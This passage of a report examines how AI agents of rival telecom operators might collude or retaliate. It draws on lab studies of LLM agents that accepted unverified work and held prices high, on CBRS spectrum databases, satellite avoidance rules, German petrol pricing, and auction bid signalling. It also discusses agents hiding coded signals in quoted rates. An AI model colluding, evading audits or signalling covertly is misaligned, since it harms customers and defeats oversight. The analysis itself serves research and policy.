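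When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, while the remaining agent continued to accept it in 56 to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. While the reward continued, newcomers of the same model joined the collusion within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs. Wiping both agents' memories after the reward stopped ended the collusion every time. If this carries over to pricing, an operator that replaces its own agent may still face a rival's agent that remembers the old arrangement.

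### Agents from one supplier or several

Rival operators that buy models from the same supplier may end up with agents that behave alike. Cahyono cites research in which models from the same family were more likely to settle on the same choice without communicating. Prices may stay above the competitive level even if one operator buys a cheaper model from that supplier. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek agent with a 14-billion-parameter one, the price was still 21% above that level. It took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, as the smaller agent gradually learned to follow the larger one's steady price.

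Similar agents can interfere with each other on shared networks. Identical radars chose the same gap in the band, and identical load balancers overshot at the same time. If competing operators used agents from the same supplier, the result could therefore be both higher prices and less stable networks. One update from that supplier could also change every rival's behaviour on the same day, and Albayaydh and Zhao warn that nothing in the protocol would reveal the change.

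Different types of algorithm coordinated poorly when paired in tests by Keppo and colleagues. A language model and a Q-learner never settled within 1,000 rounds, and their final prices were only 2 to 8% above the competitive level. The researchers suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different algorithms.

The evidence for that policy is weaker than it looks, because the Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner and its estimates suited that partner. Calvano and colleagues' agents took tens of thousands of rounds to recover from a change of partner. Bichler and colleagues also paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it otherwise. The language model matched the rule's price from round 3, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum. This was a single run, but it shows that agents with different designs can reach high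 prices together.

Keppo and colleagues report no pairings of language models from two suppliers, the case that matters most for operators. The closest evidence comes from Cahyono's programming game, where collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model and the reward continued. Using several suppliers would probably slow coordination but is unlikely to prevent it reliably.

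### Agreements in words

In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, each agent saw only the others' prices, so any coordination was tacit. In an open agreement, one agent states terms and another accepts them, as agents already do in the telecom negotiations. If their proposals contained two roaming rates instead of a bandwidth and a processor speed, the same exchange of messages would fix prices, and A2A would deliver the messages just as well.

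Free text blurs the distinction. Suppose an agent proposes a way to split a radio band and justifies it by saying that it plans to hold its retail price at 20 euros to keep the market stable. The rival's agent can accept the split without mentioning the price, and then match that price. Operators could reduce this risk by limiting messages to technical quantities. They would lose little in a negotiation like the one above, where the agents could judge each offer by its predicted delay alone.

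Messages leave a record for investigators, whatever their legal status, but an investigator who searched them for an agreement would have missed most of the collusion in Cahyono's programming game. Only 9 of the 45 pairs started with an explicit agreement, and the agents in the other 36 relaxed the rule without one.

Asking the agents directly worked better in one small test. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and told them that the partner would lose points if the answer was no. Colluding agents gave 60 answers and never lied to protect their partner. But the question was about a simple fact, not an agent's reasons for a price.

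## Automated systems of rival operators already in use

Researchers choose the conditions under which laboratory agents bargain and set prices, but software from different organisations already shares a radio band, steers satellites past one another and sets petrol prices outside the laboratory. Written rules for the band and for satellites settle many conflicts in advance. Competing petrol stations have no such rules, and their margins rose in areas where all of them seem to have installed pricing software.

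### Three tiers in one band

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) covers 3.55 to 3.7 GHz in the United States. The FCC, the American communications regulator, adopted rules in 2015 that let commercial users share the band with federal users, according to its order of July 2026 (FCC 2026). The order calls the software that manages access an automated frequency coordinator. Users fall into three tiers. Navy radars and other established users come first, then firms that bought priority licences, then general users, who need no such licence. General users must accept interference from every tier, including their own, according to NTIA, the agency that manages the federal government's spectrum.

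A radio may transmit only after a database called a Spectrum Access System has authorised it. Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System* says the database issues short-term leases and controls the channel and power of lower-priority radios. Competing companies run these databases, and a network operator signs up with one. Each database decides for many operators at once, so it is not quite an agent in the sense used so far, but it is still one firm's software making decisions about spectrum that its rivals' customers share.

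On 30 September 2025, the databases' shared record listed 423,016 radios and 1,264,983 permissions to transmit, according to *CBRS by the Numbers* (2025) by RED Technologies, one of the database companies.

### How rival databases reach the same answer

Two databases that each knew only their own customers could easily approve too many radios near the same Navy base. They avoid this with a procedure that all of them run every 24 hours. WInnForum's *Coordinated Periodic Activities Policy* (2018), from the industry body that writes the band's standards, sets out the steps:

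1. At an agreed time, each database makes a full record of its active radios and permissions, the areas of priority licence holders, and the sensors that detect radar.
2. Each database downloads the records of all the others and updates its copy of the regulator's data.
3. Each cancels permissions that break a fixed rule. For example, a radio with permissions from two databases at once loses them.
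4. Each database separately calculates how much power the remaining radios may use without harming higher-tier users. It also works out which radios must stop if a protected radar becomes active.
5. At a second agreed time, the databases apply the results to their own customers. Five minutes later they may start approving new permissions.

The databases reach consistent results without negotiating because they apply the same method to the same records. Google Cloud says the shared algorithm adjusts radios' power "in an equitable way". The shared method leaves a database operator little room to win customers by allowing their radios more power, and its rivals could in principle notice if it tried, because they calculate from the same data.

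New requests also arrive between the nightly runs, so each database gets its own margin, an amount of interference it can add without coordinating with the others. Suppose a licence holder can tolerate 100 units of interference and existing radios cause 80. If two databases each approved radios to fill the remaining 20, the total would reach 120. If each has a margin of 10, the total cannot exceed 100. Agents that balance traffic between two links overshoot in the same way when each tries to correct the whole imbalance.

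This stability requires slower adjustment. A daily calculation suits masts that stay in one place, but agents that change channels every few seconds would need either a much faster exchange or larger margins, which leave more of the band unused.

### What the databases leave to the operators

The nightly calculation protects higher tiers from lower ones, but it doesn't protect general users from each other. On 1 July 2024, 71.4% of radios belonged only to the general tier, according to Boulware and Romaniello's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*. In 41% of American counties, users collectively occupied all 15 channels. Not every channel was necessarily full everywhere in those counties, but two internet providers in the same small town may well want the same one. Their situation is then close to that of the operators in the one-slot game, although the database still caps their transmit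 power.

Some operators have begun to use learning software to manage their requests to the spectrum database. Federated Wireless, the largest database company, sells a product that predicts how signals will travel and continually adjusts an operator's requests, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Federated Wireless Spectrum AI*. The company claims that early customers cut their planning time by up to 90%, but that figure measures the benefit to a single customer. If two neighbours in the lowest tier both used the product, each system would be adjusting to a band that the other was also changing, so an engineer would want to test them together before trusting either result.

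It is hard to tell from public data how much neighbours in the band interfere with each other. Participants in a 2026 panel put the number of radios at more than 430,000, but Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* notes that device counts don't measure how much the radios are used, and that the database companies have not published their coverage data. The evidence so far suggests that competing firms can run one automated system for hundreds of thousands of radios under common rules. There is much less evidence about the quality of service that a general user gets next to a busy rival.

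The main dispute in 2026 is over the rules themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* reports that the FCC has asked whether to raise the power limits, and that a July 2025 budget law ordering the auction of 800 MHz of spectrum did not exempt the CBRS band. In October, supporters still feared both higher power limits and an auction of the band, according to Neenan's *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (2026). Much of their evidence is commissioned, including a report paid for by one coalition, which found that 75% of some 1,500 private networks in the country use the band (Broadband Breakfast, *CBRS Proponent Studies*). The databases cannot settle this dispute because the power limits are fixed inputs to their shared algorithm.

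Competition between the databases is also shrinking. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Google will close its database on 10 June 2027 and that Federated already had about 85% of the market in June 2026. Federated has warned Google's customers that a rush of late requests could interrupt their service. With most radios in one database, the nightly exchange between rivals matters less, and a fault in that database would affect most of the band.

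### Satellites that could dodge into each other

When two satellites are due to pass too close to each other, only one should move. If both move, they may end up on a collision course again. This is more likely when software on each operator's satellites plans their manoeuvres and neither operator knows what the other's satellites will do.

This example uses invented losses to show the operators' incentives. An operator that moves its satellite loses 1 in propellant. If neither satellite moves, the risk of a crash is a loss of 20 for each operator. If both move without coordinating, a smaller risk remains, and each operator loses 5 on top of the propellant.

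| Loss to an operator that... | if the other moves | if the other holds its course |
|---|---|---|
| moves | 6 | 1 |
| holds its course | 0 | 20 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, and in each exactly one satellite moves. The operators only have to agree on which one moves. Neither then gains by breaking the agreement, so they need no threat of retaliation to enforce it. Splitting a radio band is much harder, because each operator gains by using its rival's half as well.

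In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed on which side would move when their spacecraft might collide. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites avoid collisions autonomously. Under the *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* (2021), they move out of the way and NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths. The stated reason is to ensure that the two parties "do not inadvertently maneuver into one another". If a Starlink satellite cannot move, for instance after a failed launch or a propulsion fault, the NASA spacecraft would have to move instead.

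The rule works only if each side knows the other's plans, so SpaceX supplies its satellites' predicted paths at least three times a day and reports any satellite that can no longer manoeuvre. NASA supplies the results of checks for close approaches equally often. SpaceX expects NASA's spacecraft to stay on course, so an unannounced manoeuvre could create a collision risk. NASA therefore has to tell SpaceX about any short-notice manoeuvre that nobody has checked against Starlink's paths, with at least eight hours' warning for an emergency change.

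Both parties promise only "reasonable efforts", neither pays the other, and the agreement creates no legal claims beyond existing law. These terms are probably enough here because a collision would hurt both sides, but they would not suit a deal in which one side could profit by cheating.

Most satellite operators still handle close approaches through calls and emails, and a manoeuvre can take several days to plan, according to an undated NASA article. They also disagree on when to act. Some want a warning when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000, others at 1 in 1,000,000 or lower. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, only the more cautious operator would see a reason to act, and it might struggle to get the other to respond.

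A newer arrangement lets operators decide case by case which of them moves. Operators submit their planned paths to a screening service that NASA and SpaceX designed and SpaceX runs. They quickly receive a list of close approaches and can accept responsibility for moving. NASA tested the service with Starling, a group of four small spacecraft. Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach to a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre autonomously. Under the 2021 agreement, the Starlink satellite would have moved.

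The test resolved one close approach between organisations that don't compete for customers. A rival satellite internet company would have to give its planned movements to a competitor and rely on that competitor's calculations. An outside check would help, and the US Office of Space Commerce agreed to evaluate SpaceX's software, as it announced in *NOAA, SpaceX Enter Cooperative Agreement for Automated Collision Avoidance R&D*.

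### Petrol stations that share a market

Neither CBRS nor satellite traffic involves prices. Electricity markets do, but the power plants that learned to punish a low bid in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's work were simulated. The best-known field evidence on pricing software is the study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

German petrol stations have to report each price change to a public office almost immediately, so the researchers could follow about 16,000 stations minute by minute from 2016 to 2018. They could not see which stations used pricing software, because retailers and suppliers keep that secret. Trade publications suggested only that the software became widely available in 2017.

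In a full draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) inferred adoption from changes in three markers of a station's behaviour: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival's change. They used a statistical test to find the week in which each marker changed most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter if two markers changed within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations. Stations that began changing prices more often went from an average of six changes a day to nine, and those that began responding faster to rivals did so after 54 minutes instead of 64.

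Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in an article with the same title that the published version uses four markers, dropping the size of price changes and adding how strongly prices respond to crude oil and to the weather. Like the earlier version, it finds that about a fifth of stations adopted.

The researchers estimated the effect of adoption on a station's margins, meaning the price after tax minus the wholesale cost, by using the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted the software. Comparing adopters directly with other stations would have been misleading, because adopters were more often in dense areas with many competitors. If many of the brand's other stations had adopted, headquarters had probably promoted or subsidised the software, for reasons that had little to do with any one station's local market.

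The estimates changed between versions, starting with a working paper that Assad posted in 2020:

| Change in margin | 2020 version | 2021 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adopter | 9%, only with local rivals | 9% | About 15% |
| One of two local stations adopts | None | None | None |
| All local stations adopt | 28% | 38% | Almost 40% |

The last row covers markets with two stations in the first two versions, and with two or three in the final one. In the 2021 draft, the increase for two stations was 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. The size of the effect depends on how the researchers measured it, but in every version margins rose only where all competing stations adopted the software, and stations without a local rival gained little or nothing. Better demand prediction alone should have helped those stations too, so the pattern suggests that competition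 weakened.

### A year's delay

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the software was learning not to compete. They also found that a station in such a market became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

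The delay is hard to interpret. At nine price changes a day, a petrol station makes about 3,300 a year. The simulated Q-learners in the large audit trained for two million periods, equivalent to roughly 600 years of price changes at a station. If the stations' software learned to keep prices high within a year, it learned far more efficiently than those agents. That is possible, since suppliers train their software on past data before it sets prices. The delay may also reflect the time owners needed to trust the software, although one supplier says that 80 to 90% of them do not change its default operation.

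Matching a price cut does not prove a threat either. Ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does, as the experiments with cloned markets showed, and researchers could not force a German station to cut its price and compare the responses. The finding is also partly circular, because a faster response to rivals was one of the markers used to identify adopters. But the markers don't explain why stations responded faster to cuts and not to rises, so this part of the finding is stronger evidence.

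### How far inferred adoption can be trusted

Sharp changes in behaviour were common. In the 2021 draft, 13,133 stations had a significant change in at least one of the three markers. If a station's three dates fell at random over the three years, two of them would land within four weeks of each other about 15% of the time, so some of the supposed adopters probably had matching dates by chance. But more than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring and summer of 2017, far more than chance would produce, which suggests a real change around the time the software arrived.

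The change may not have been the adoption of software in every case. A brand that revised its pricing policy in 2017 could have changed both its stations' behaviour and their margins, and the comparison between brands would not distinguish this from the effect of software. A German trade magazine had described the Danish supplier a2i as available in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it was never active there.

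A station might also look like an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted. The researchers reply that in about 390 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, only one station ever showed signs of adoption. The most striking result depends on only about 100 markets where both stations adopted, many of them too late for the data to cover much of the period after the one-year delay.

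Random mistakes in classifying stations would normally make an effect look smaller, so they don't easily explain why margins rose only where all stations adopted. On balance, the study is good evidence that something about automated pricing weakened competition in this market, but weaker evidence that agents learned to retaliate. It cannot establish whether the competing stations had bought the same product. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities take a census of pricing software, which would mean researchers no longer had to infer its use.

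German petrol stations had come to adjust their prices more than 20 times a day, but since 1 April 2026 the law has allowed them to raise prices only once a day, at noon. They may still cut prices at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) estimates that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre after the change, with no clear effect on diesel. The estimate covers only about four weeks during an energy crisis and has no unaffected stations for comparison, and the effect was largest right after the change. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that slower, more predictable agents are better for customers. A common timetable helps rival databases agree on who may transmit, but it may also help rival sellers avoid competing on price.

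### Who sets the rules

These systems differ most in how much they leave for each firm's software to decide.

| System | Who set the rules | How conflicts are settled | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRS databases | Regulator and industry body | Same calculation every night | New permissions within a margin |
| Starlink and NASA, 2021 | The two parties | Starlink moves | How to move |
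| Starlink screening service | SpaceX, with NASA | One side accepts the duty to move | How to move |
| German petrol stations | Each retailer, within public reporting and timing rules | No common protocol | The price |

It is unclear from NASA's account whether software or a person accepted the duty to move in the Starling test, although software planned and flew the manoeuvre. In both the band and the orbits, engineers and officials had already made most of the hard strategic choice by deciding whose claim comes first. A radio that does not follow their decision loses its permission to transmit. The good record of such systems is therefore a reason to write common rules, but only weak evidence of how agents would behave if they had to bargain over the same resources themselves.

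No telecom operator in the 2026 deployments described so far lets its agent negotiate spectrum, roaming or interconnection directly with a rival's agent. The CBRS databases come closest, but they exchange records rather than offers. Private trials may exist, since operators keep most roaming and interconnection terms confidential.

If operators connect their agents, they could resolve technical conflicts using the CBRS model. Two internet providers could exchange forecasts of their spare capacity at fixed times, run the same calculation and each keep a margin for sudden changes. This would prevent the overshooting that occurs when both reroute traffic at once, but they would have to reveal more to each other than they do now. The model doesn't suit wholesale roaming rates, because rivals that used a shared calculation to set their prices would no longer be competing on price.

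## Past disputes: collusion and retaliation between operators run by people

Operators used wholesale rates to soften competition long before software set any prices. They have also warned off rivals through their bids in spectrum auctions and cut links between their networks to get better terms. People made these decisions, so the disputes give a baseline for what agents might do for the same owners.

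### A fee for completing each other's calls

When a customer of one operator calls a customer of another, the second operator completes the call and charges the first a fee. The two have to agree on this fee, so competitors have a legitimate reason to discuss it. In 1998 Mark Armstrong and, separately, Jean-Jacques Laffont, Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole warned that operators could use a high fee to collude.

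Lecture slides by Tirole give the formula. If half of an operator's calls go to its rival's network, a call costs the operator on average

c + (a − t) / 2

where c is the true cost of a call, a is the fee and t is the true cost of completing the call. Suppose a minute costs 2 cents in total, of which completing it costs 1 cent, and retail competition leaves each operator a margin of 1 cent over its average cost. These numbers are invented.

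| Cents per minute | Fee of 1 cent | Fee of 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the call stays on the operator's own network | 2 | 2 |
| Cost if the call goes to the rival's network | 2 | 6 |
| Average cost | 2 | 4 |
| Retail price | 3 | 5 |
| Profit after the fees cancel out | 1 | 3 |

Each operator receives as much in fees as it pays, so the net cost of a minute is still 2 cents and the profit on it has tripled. But if an operator cuts its retail price, its customers tend to call more, and it pays the rival 5 cents for half of the extra minutes. This deterrent is weaker if a price cut wins many customers, because more calls then stay on the operator's own network.

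Here the operators soften competition by agreeing on the fee, and each then sets its retail price independently. No threat of retaliation is needed to keep the retail price high, so an investigator who forced one operator to cut its price might see no retaliation.

### When customers also pay every month

This result depends on customers paying only by the minute. If they also pay a monthly charge, the collusive effect disappears in the basic model. A high interconnection fee still makes calls more expensive, but it also makes each customer more valuable, because other networks pay to reach that customer. Operators compete for customers by cutting the monthly charge until the extra profit is gone.

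The result can reverse when operators charge different prices for calls within and between networks. *Using 'Bill and Keep' Interconnect Arrangements to Soften Network Competition* (Gans and King, 2000) shows that an interconnection fee below cost can then keep subscription prices high. With a fee of zero in the example, a call to the rival's network costs the operator 1 cent and a call within its own network costs 2 cents. If call prices follow these costs, customers prefer the smaller network because more of their calls leave it. An operator that cuts its monthly charge to gain customers becomes less attractive as it grows, so neither operator tries very hard to grow.

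In practice, operators have usually set these fees above cost, which Valletti calls an apparent puzzle. One explanation is that mobile operators also charge fixed-line networks for completing calls, and a large gap between the two fees would give firms a reason to reroute calls. Another is that high fees can shut out newcomers. Tangerås (2010), in *Network Competition*, finds that operators once again gain from high fees if the monthly charge has even a weak effect on how much people call.

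A regulator therefore can't tell from a low fee alone that customers are getting a good deal. Two agents negotiating the fee to maximise their owners' profits might choose a high or a low one, depending on how customers pay. They could soften competition this way without detecting that they were doing so.

### Roaming before and after steering

The consultancy Oxera explains that a home operator needs an agreement with at least one host in each country. Stumpf (2001) writes in *Prospects for improving competition in mobile roaming* that competition between hosts was weak because there were few of them, they could see each other's wholesale tariffs, and home operators had too little control over which network a customer's phone chose.

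Steering gave hosts a reason to undercut each other that they had mostly lacked. Suppose two hosts each charge €2 per unit and a home operator's customers use 100 units in total. If phones connect to either host at random, each host sells 50 units and takes in €100. A host that cuts its rate to €1.80 still sells 50 units, so its revenue falls to €90. If the home operator can steer phones, it can send all 100 units to the cheaper host, which then takes in €180.

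It also made exclusive deals easier to keep. Operators formed international alliances whose members promised to buy roaming from one another at a jointly negotiated rate, so a host outside the alliance could offer a lower rate and still get no traffic. Within an alliance, a high rate can work much like a high fee for completing calls, because the payments roughly cancel out while each member's cost per roaming call stays high.

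Retail customers put little pressure on roaming rates because few people choose an operator for its roaming prices. National regulators also had difficulty acting because the host and home operators are in different countries. The European Union regarded high roaming prices as an obstacle to free movement and began capping them in 2007. BEREC reviewed the rules in 2010, when the European Commission had to consider alternatives to price caps, but the caps remained in place.

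Since 2017, operators in the EU have had to let customers roam at domestic prices within fair-use limits. The home operator now bears the wholesale cost, which should give it more reason to steer phones to cheaper host networks. But operators in tourist countries sell more roaming than they buy, so they would still gain from higher wholesale rates.

### Messages in the last three digits

Spectrum auctions give a much more detailed record of retaliation, because the FCC published every bid. The agency sold many licences at once, over many rounds. After each round, bidders saw who had bid on each licence and how much, and the auction ended only when a round passed without a new bid. The auction of August 1996 to January 1997 offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered markets.

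Bidders typed their bids in whole dollars. In a bid of several hundred thousand dollars, the last three digits cost almost nothing, so a bidder could use them to name a market. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, follow a fight between US West and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378:

1. In round 59, US West outbid McLeod in Rochester. It also bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $287,000.
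2. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, but then bid for Rochester again.
3. In round 64, US West raised its Rochester bid and bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another market where McLeod was leading.
4. McLeod took Marshalltown back and stopped bidding for Rochester, which US West won.

Retaliation also worked without codes. When NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast outbid NextWave in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for about 100 rounds. NextWave retook Harrisburg and left Canton to NorthCoast.

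The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998) explains that a bidder might bid because it wanted the licence, had to stay active to keep its right to bid, or wanted to raise a rival's costs. Its rivals could not always tell which, but adding a market number to the bid as a code made the message clearer and removed most of the doubt.

The best-known complaint came from High Plains Wireless, which wanted licences in Lubbock and Amarillo, Texas. It accused Mercury PCS of ending bids with 264, Lubbock's market number, to threaten it in Amarillo. RCR Wireless News reports that Mercury stopped bidding for Amarillo once High Plains gave up on Lubbock. According to the FCC, Mercury replied that many bidders used such numbers and that it had broken no rule.

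The FCC proposed fining Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 per signal, and temporarily withheld nine of its licences, according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The Justice Department sued Mercury and two other bidders in November 1998. The three bidders settled without a penalty or a finding of guilt by promising not to use codes again, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*. By then the FCC had changed its software to make the codes impossible.

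### What the signals were worth

Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department, searched all 23,157 bids and confirmed 37 cases of retaliation, whether or not the bids contained codes. In 19 of them, the retaliating bidder made the winning bid on the contested licence within five rounds. They estimated that signalling reduced the revenue from those licences by $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion.

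That looks negligible, but the bidders who signalled did very well overall. Only six of the 153 did so regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. In the two blocks open to all bidders, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34. After adjusting for differences between markets and for the unusually high prices that Sprint paid, Cramton and Schwartz estimate $3.06 and $4.41, a discount of about 31%. (Their own figure of 36% appears to be a difference in logarithms.)

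They suggest that the threat of retaliation lowered prices even where nobody carried it out. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which an effective threat is seldom carried out. But the six may have been more disciplined buyers who would have paid less anyway. The bids are good evidence that operators retaliated and that rivals often gave way, but how much this cost the government is far less certain.

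### Rules that hid the signals

The FCC first stopped bidders from choosing the exact digits of their bids, which some had used to signal to rivals. Under "click-box" bidding, a bidder instead picks an amount from a short menu, typically with nine choices. This did not stop retaliation. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a case from 2006, when Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii. T-Mobile retook the high bid in Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading. It was T-Mobile's only bid for Columbia in the auction. Cavalier then retook the high bid in Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

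The FCC also hid the bidders' names until the end of its 2008 auction. Bajari and Yeo, using the strictest of several tests, found 38 apparent bouts of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008, although the later auction had more than twice as many bids. The 17 may be mostly coincidences, since bidders could not see whom to punish. At the same rate per bid, coincidence would account for about 8 of the 38 in 2006. This estimate is rough, because the two auctions differed in their licences and bidders as well as their rules. Bajari and Yeo don't treat the drop as proof that anonymity worked.

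### Three rounds in Germany

In October 1999, Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile spectrum to its four existing operators. Observers expected days of bidding, but it ended after three rounds. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, report these leading bids, in millions of marks:

| Round | Blocks 1 to 5, each | Blocks 6 to 9, each | Block 10 (larger) |
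|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.36 (Mannesmann) | 40.00 (Mannesmann) | 56.00 (Mannesmann) |
| 2 | 40.01 (T-Mobil) | 40.00 (Mannesmann) | 56.00 (Mannesmann) |
| 3 | No new bids | No new bids | No new bids |

Adding 10% to 36.36 gives almost exactly 40, so the first round looks like an offer for T-Mobil to take five blocks at about 40 million each and leave the rest to Mannesmann. T-Mobil did so. The two smaller operators, which already had plenty of spectrum, dropped out.

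Many economists saw this as collusion. Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, argue that it needn't have been. Suppose each large operator values a fifth block at 60 million and a sixth at 50 million. If both bid for more than five, the price rises to about 50 million before each drops back to five. They do better by taking five each at 40 million straight away. Under the auction's activity rule, an operator that cut its demand to five blocks could not raise it again, so its rival could count on it to stay at five.

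In a simplified version of the auction, Grimm and colleagues prove that this early split is the only equilibrium that survives a standard test for non-credible threats and small mistakes. The proof assumes that both operators know each other's valuations, which was fairly realistic for two firms of similar size in the same market. The model only partly explains the opening bid, because its bidders don't need a hint about how to divide the blocks. In the real auction, the unequal first bids probably made it easier to settle on one division at once. Either way, the government received a low price, just as customers can pay high prices to agents that never threaten each other.

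The same operators did not always manage a quick split. Seven firms bid when Germany sold third-generation licences in 2000. After one left in round 126, the other six could have ended the auction by settling for two blocks each, but all six kept bidding for three. In 2019 the newcomer 1&1 Drillisch bid against the established operators, and the auction took a record 497 rounds, according to BusinessLIVE's *Operators howl, markets hail German 5G auction* (2019). A quick split seems much harder when there are more bidders or when one has different aims.

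### Cutting the link

In the early 1900s, the Bell System refused to interconnect with competing local telephone companies until the Justice Department forced it to (Lyons, 2018). A large internet provider can do the equivalent to another by shutting down the direct link between them. Customers who connect only through one provider may then be unable to reach those who connect only through the other.

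On 5 October 2005, the American provider Level 3 stopped exchanging traffic directly with its rival Cogent. BTW Media notes that both companies' customers lost access to some destinations, though both networks could still reach most of the internet. The firms restored the link within days and agreed on new terms later that month.

Providers can also escalate disputes in stages. By February 2024, Cogent and the Japanese provider NTT no longer had direct links in Europe but still had them in six areas of the United States. Bhatia (2024), in *Analysing impact of NTT & Cogent de-peering*, warned that if those links were also cut, parts of each network would become unreachable from the other.

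Three months later, Cogent began restricting its connections with Tata, an Indian provider. Cartwright-Cox (2024), in *Cogent-TATA peering dispute?*, noticed that Tata's routes in India and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region had disappeared from Cogent's network. In a message to a customer, Cogent complained that Tata had refused for years to connect with it in Asia. Traffic between their networks there had to take a long detour, which slowed Cogent's service. An engineer, Deleskie (2024), recalled that the two networks had disconnected from each other at least once before.

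The cut left 1,575 networks with new or worse connection problems, according to an estimate posted by benjojo (2024). Of these, 930 were Cogent's customers and 645 were Tata's. Users on some networks in India could not reach one of the internet's root servers, which help computers find websites by name, because Cogent ran it. It is unclear how the dispute ended.

These numbers show why cutting links is risky for a provider, because it loses service too and wins the dispute only if its rival gives in first. If neither gives in, customers of both keep paying for a worse connection.

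### A dispute that took five years

Meta doesn't compete with Deutsche Telekom for broadband customers, but their dispute shows how slowly firms can escalate. Steptoe's *What is a fair share of cost between network operators* reports that Meta's subsidiary Edge paid to send traffic into Telekom's network through 24 private links. Edge paid about €5.8 million a year and reportedly asked for a 40% discount. Telekom offered 16%, according to Mobile Europe's *Deutsche Telekom wins Meta IP transit case*, and Meta ended the contract.

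Edge kept sending traffic but stopped paying, arguing that the two networks now exchanged traffic for free. Telekom left the links open. It probably had little choice, since its customers would have blamed it if Instagram had stopped working. Telekom sued in July 2021, and a court in Cologne ruled in its favor in May 2024. That September, Meta announced in *Why We're Having to End Our Direct Peering Relationship With Deutsche Telekom* (2024) that it would end the direct connection.

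Meta's traffic, about 3.5 terabits per second, moved to a third company's network. Telekom expanded its capacity with that company to avoid a bottleneck, according to Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom Comments on Traffic Routing Dispute with Meta*. In February 2026 an appeal court ordered Meta's subsidiary Edge to pay about €30 million for the period from March 2021 to August 2024, according to Reuters' *Meta subsidiary loses appeal against Deutsche Telekom over network services* (2026).

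Telekom also faces a complaint, which consumer and digital rights groups made to the German regulator in April 2025, that it pressures other firms by letting links fill up. The groups say Telekom keeps connections scarce so that it can charge both its customers and the services they use. A Telekom spokesperson called the accusations inaccurate in heise online's *Net neutrality*. CISPE (2025), an association of cloud providers, says its members have described similar problems since at least 2015. Retaliation is harder to prove when a link is congested than when it is missing, because customers see the same slow video whether the operator refused to expand the link on purpose or was just late.

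### What agents would change

Retaliation in these disputes depended on firms noticing what their rivals did. Bidders read each other's bids, hosts knew each other's rates, and engineers noticed missing routes within about a day. Agents would notice rivals' actions faster and could follow more of them at once. Only six bidders signalled regularly in 1996, perhaps because tracking 1,479 licences and guessing what each rival wanted took so much work. Software could do that work for every bidder between rounds.

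Agents could also hide a code in the last digits of a roaming rate quoted to five decimal places, or in the length of a route announcement, which an operator can pad to any length. Operators or regulators could copy the click-box rule by making agents quote rates in whole cents. Hiding operators' names from each other would be harder, because an operator has to know whose network it is connecting to.

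However, a code works only if the other side understands it. McLeod's staff could look up market 378 and work out what US West wanted. Two reinforcement learners trained separately would probably miss the message, as pricing agents did when they met unfamiliar partners. Language models would have a much better chance of understanding it, since they can read a market list and reason about a rival's motives.

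Automation would let the same few operators interact far more often. Roaming partners that used to renegotiate once a year could respond to each other every minute, which in theory makes both useful cooperation and collusion easier to sustain. Automation doesn't change the number of networks in a country, which mattered a great deal in the German auctions.

Speed is more dangerous in disconnections. Telekom and Meta had years to negotiate, sue and arrange another route, and users mostly kept their service. An agent with permission to shut links could mistake a rival's broken cable for a hostile cut and respond within seconds. It might also ignore the harm to its own operator's customers, unless its instructions or reward accounted for that harm. Operators could let agents reroute traffic but require a person to approve any disconnection.

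## What competition law says about agents that coordinate

When rivals all charge the same high price, competition authorities usually have to show how the firms arrived at it. The firms broke the law if their managers discussed the price, but usually not if each firm watched the others and drew its own conclusions, even though customers pay just as much. Agents make this distinction harder to apply because they can reach a high price without any contact, and because operators have lawful reasons to let their agents exchange messages.

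### What counts as an agreement

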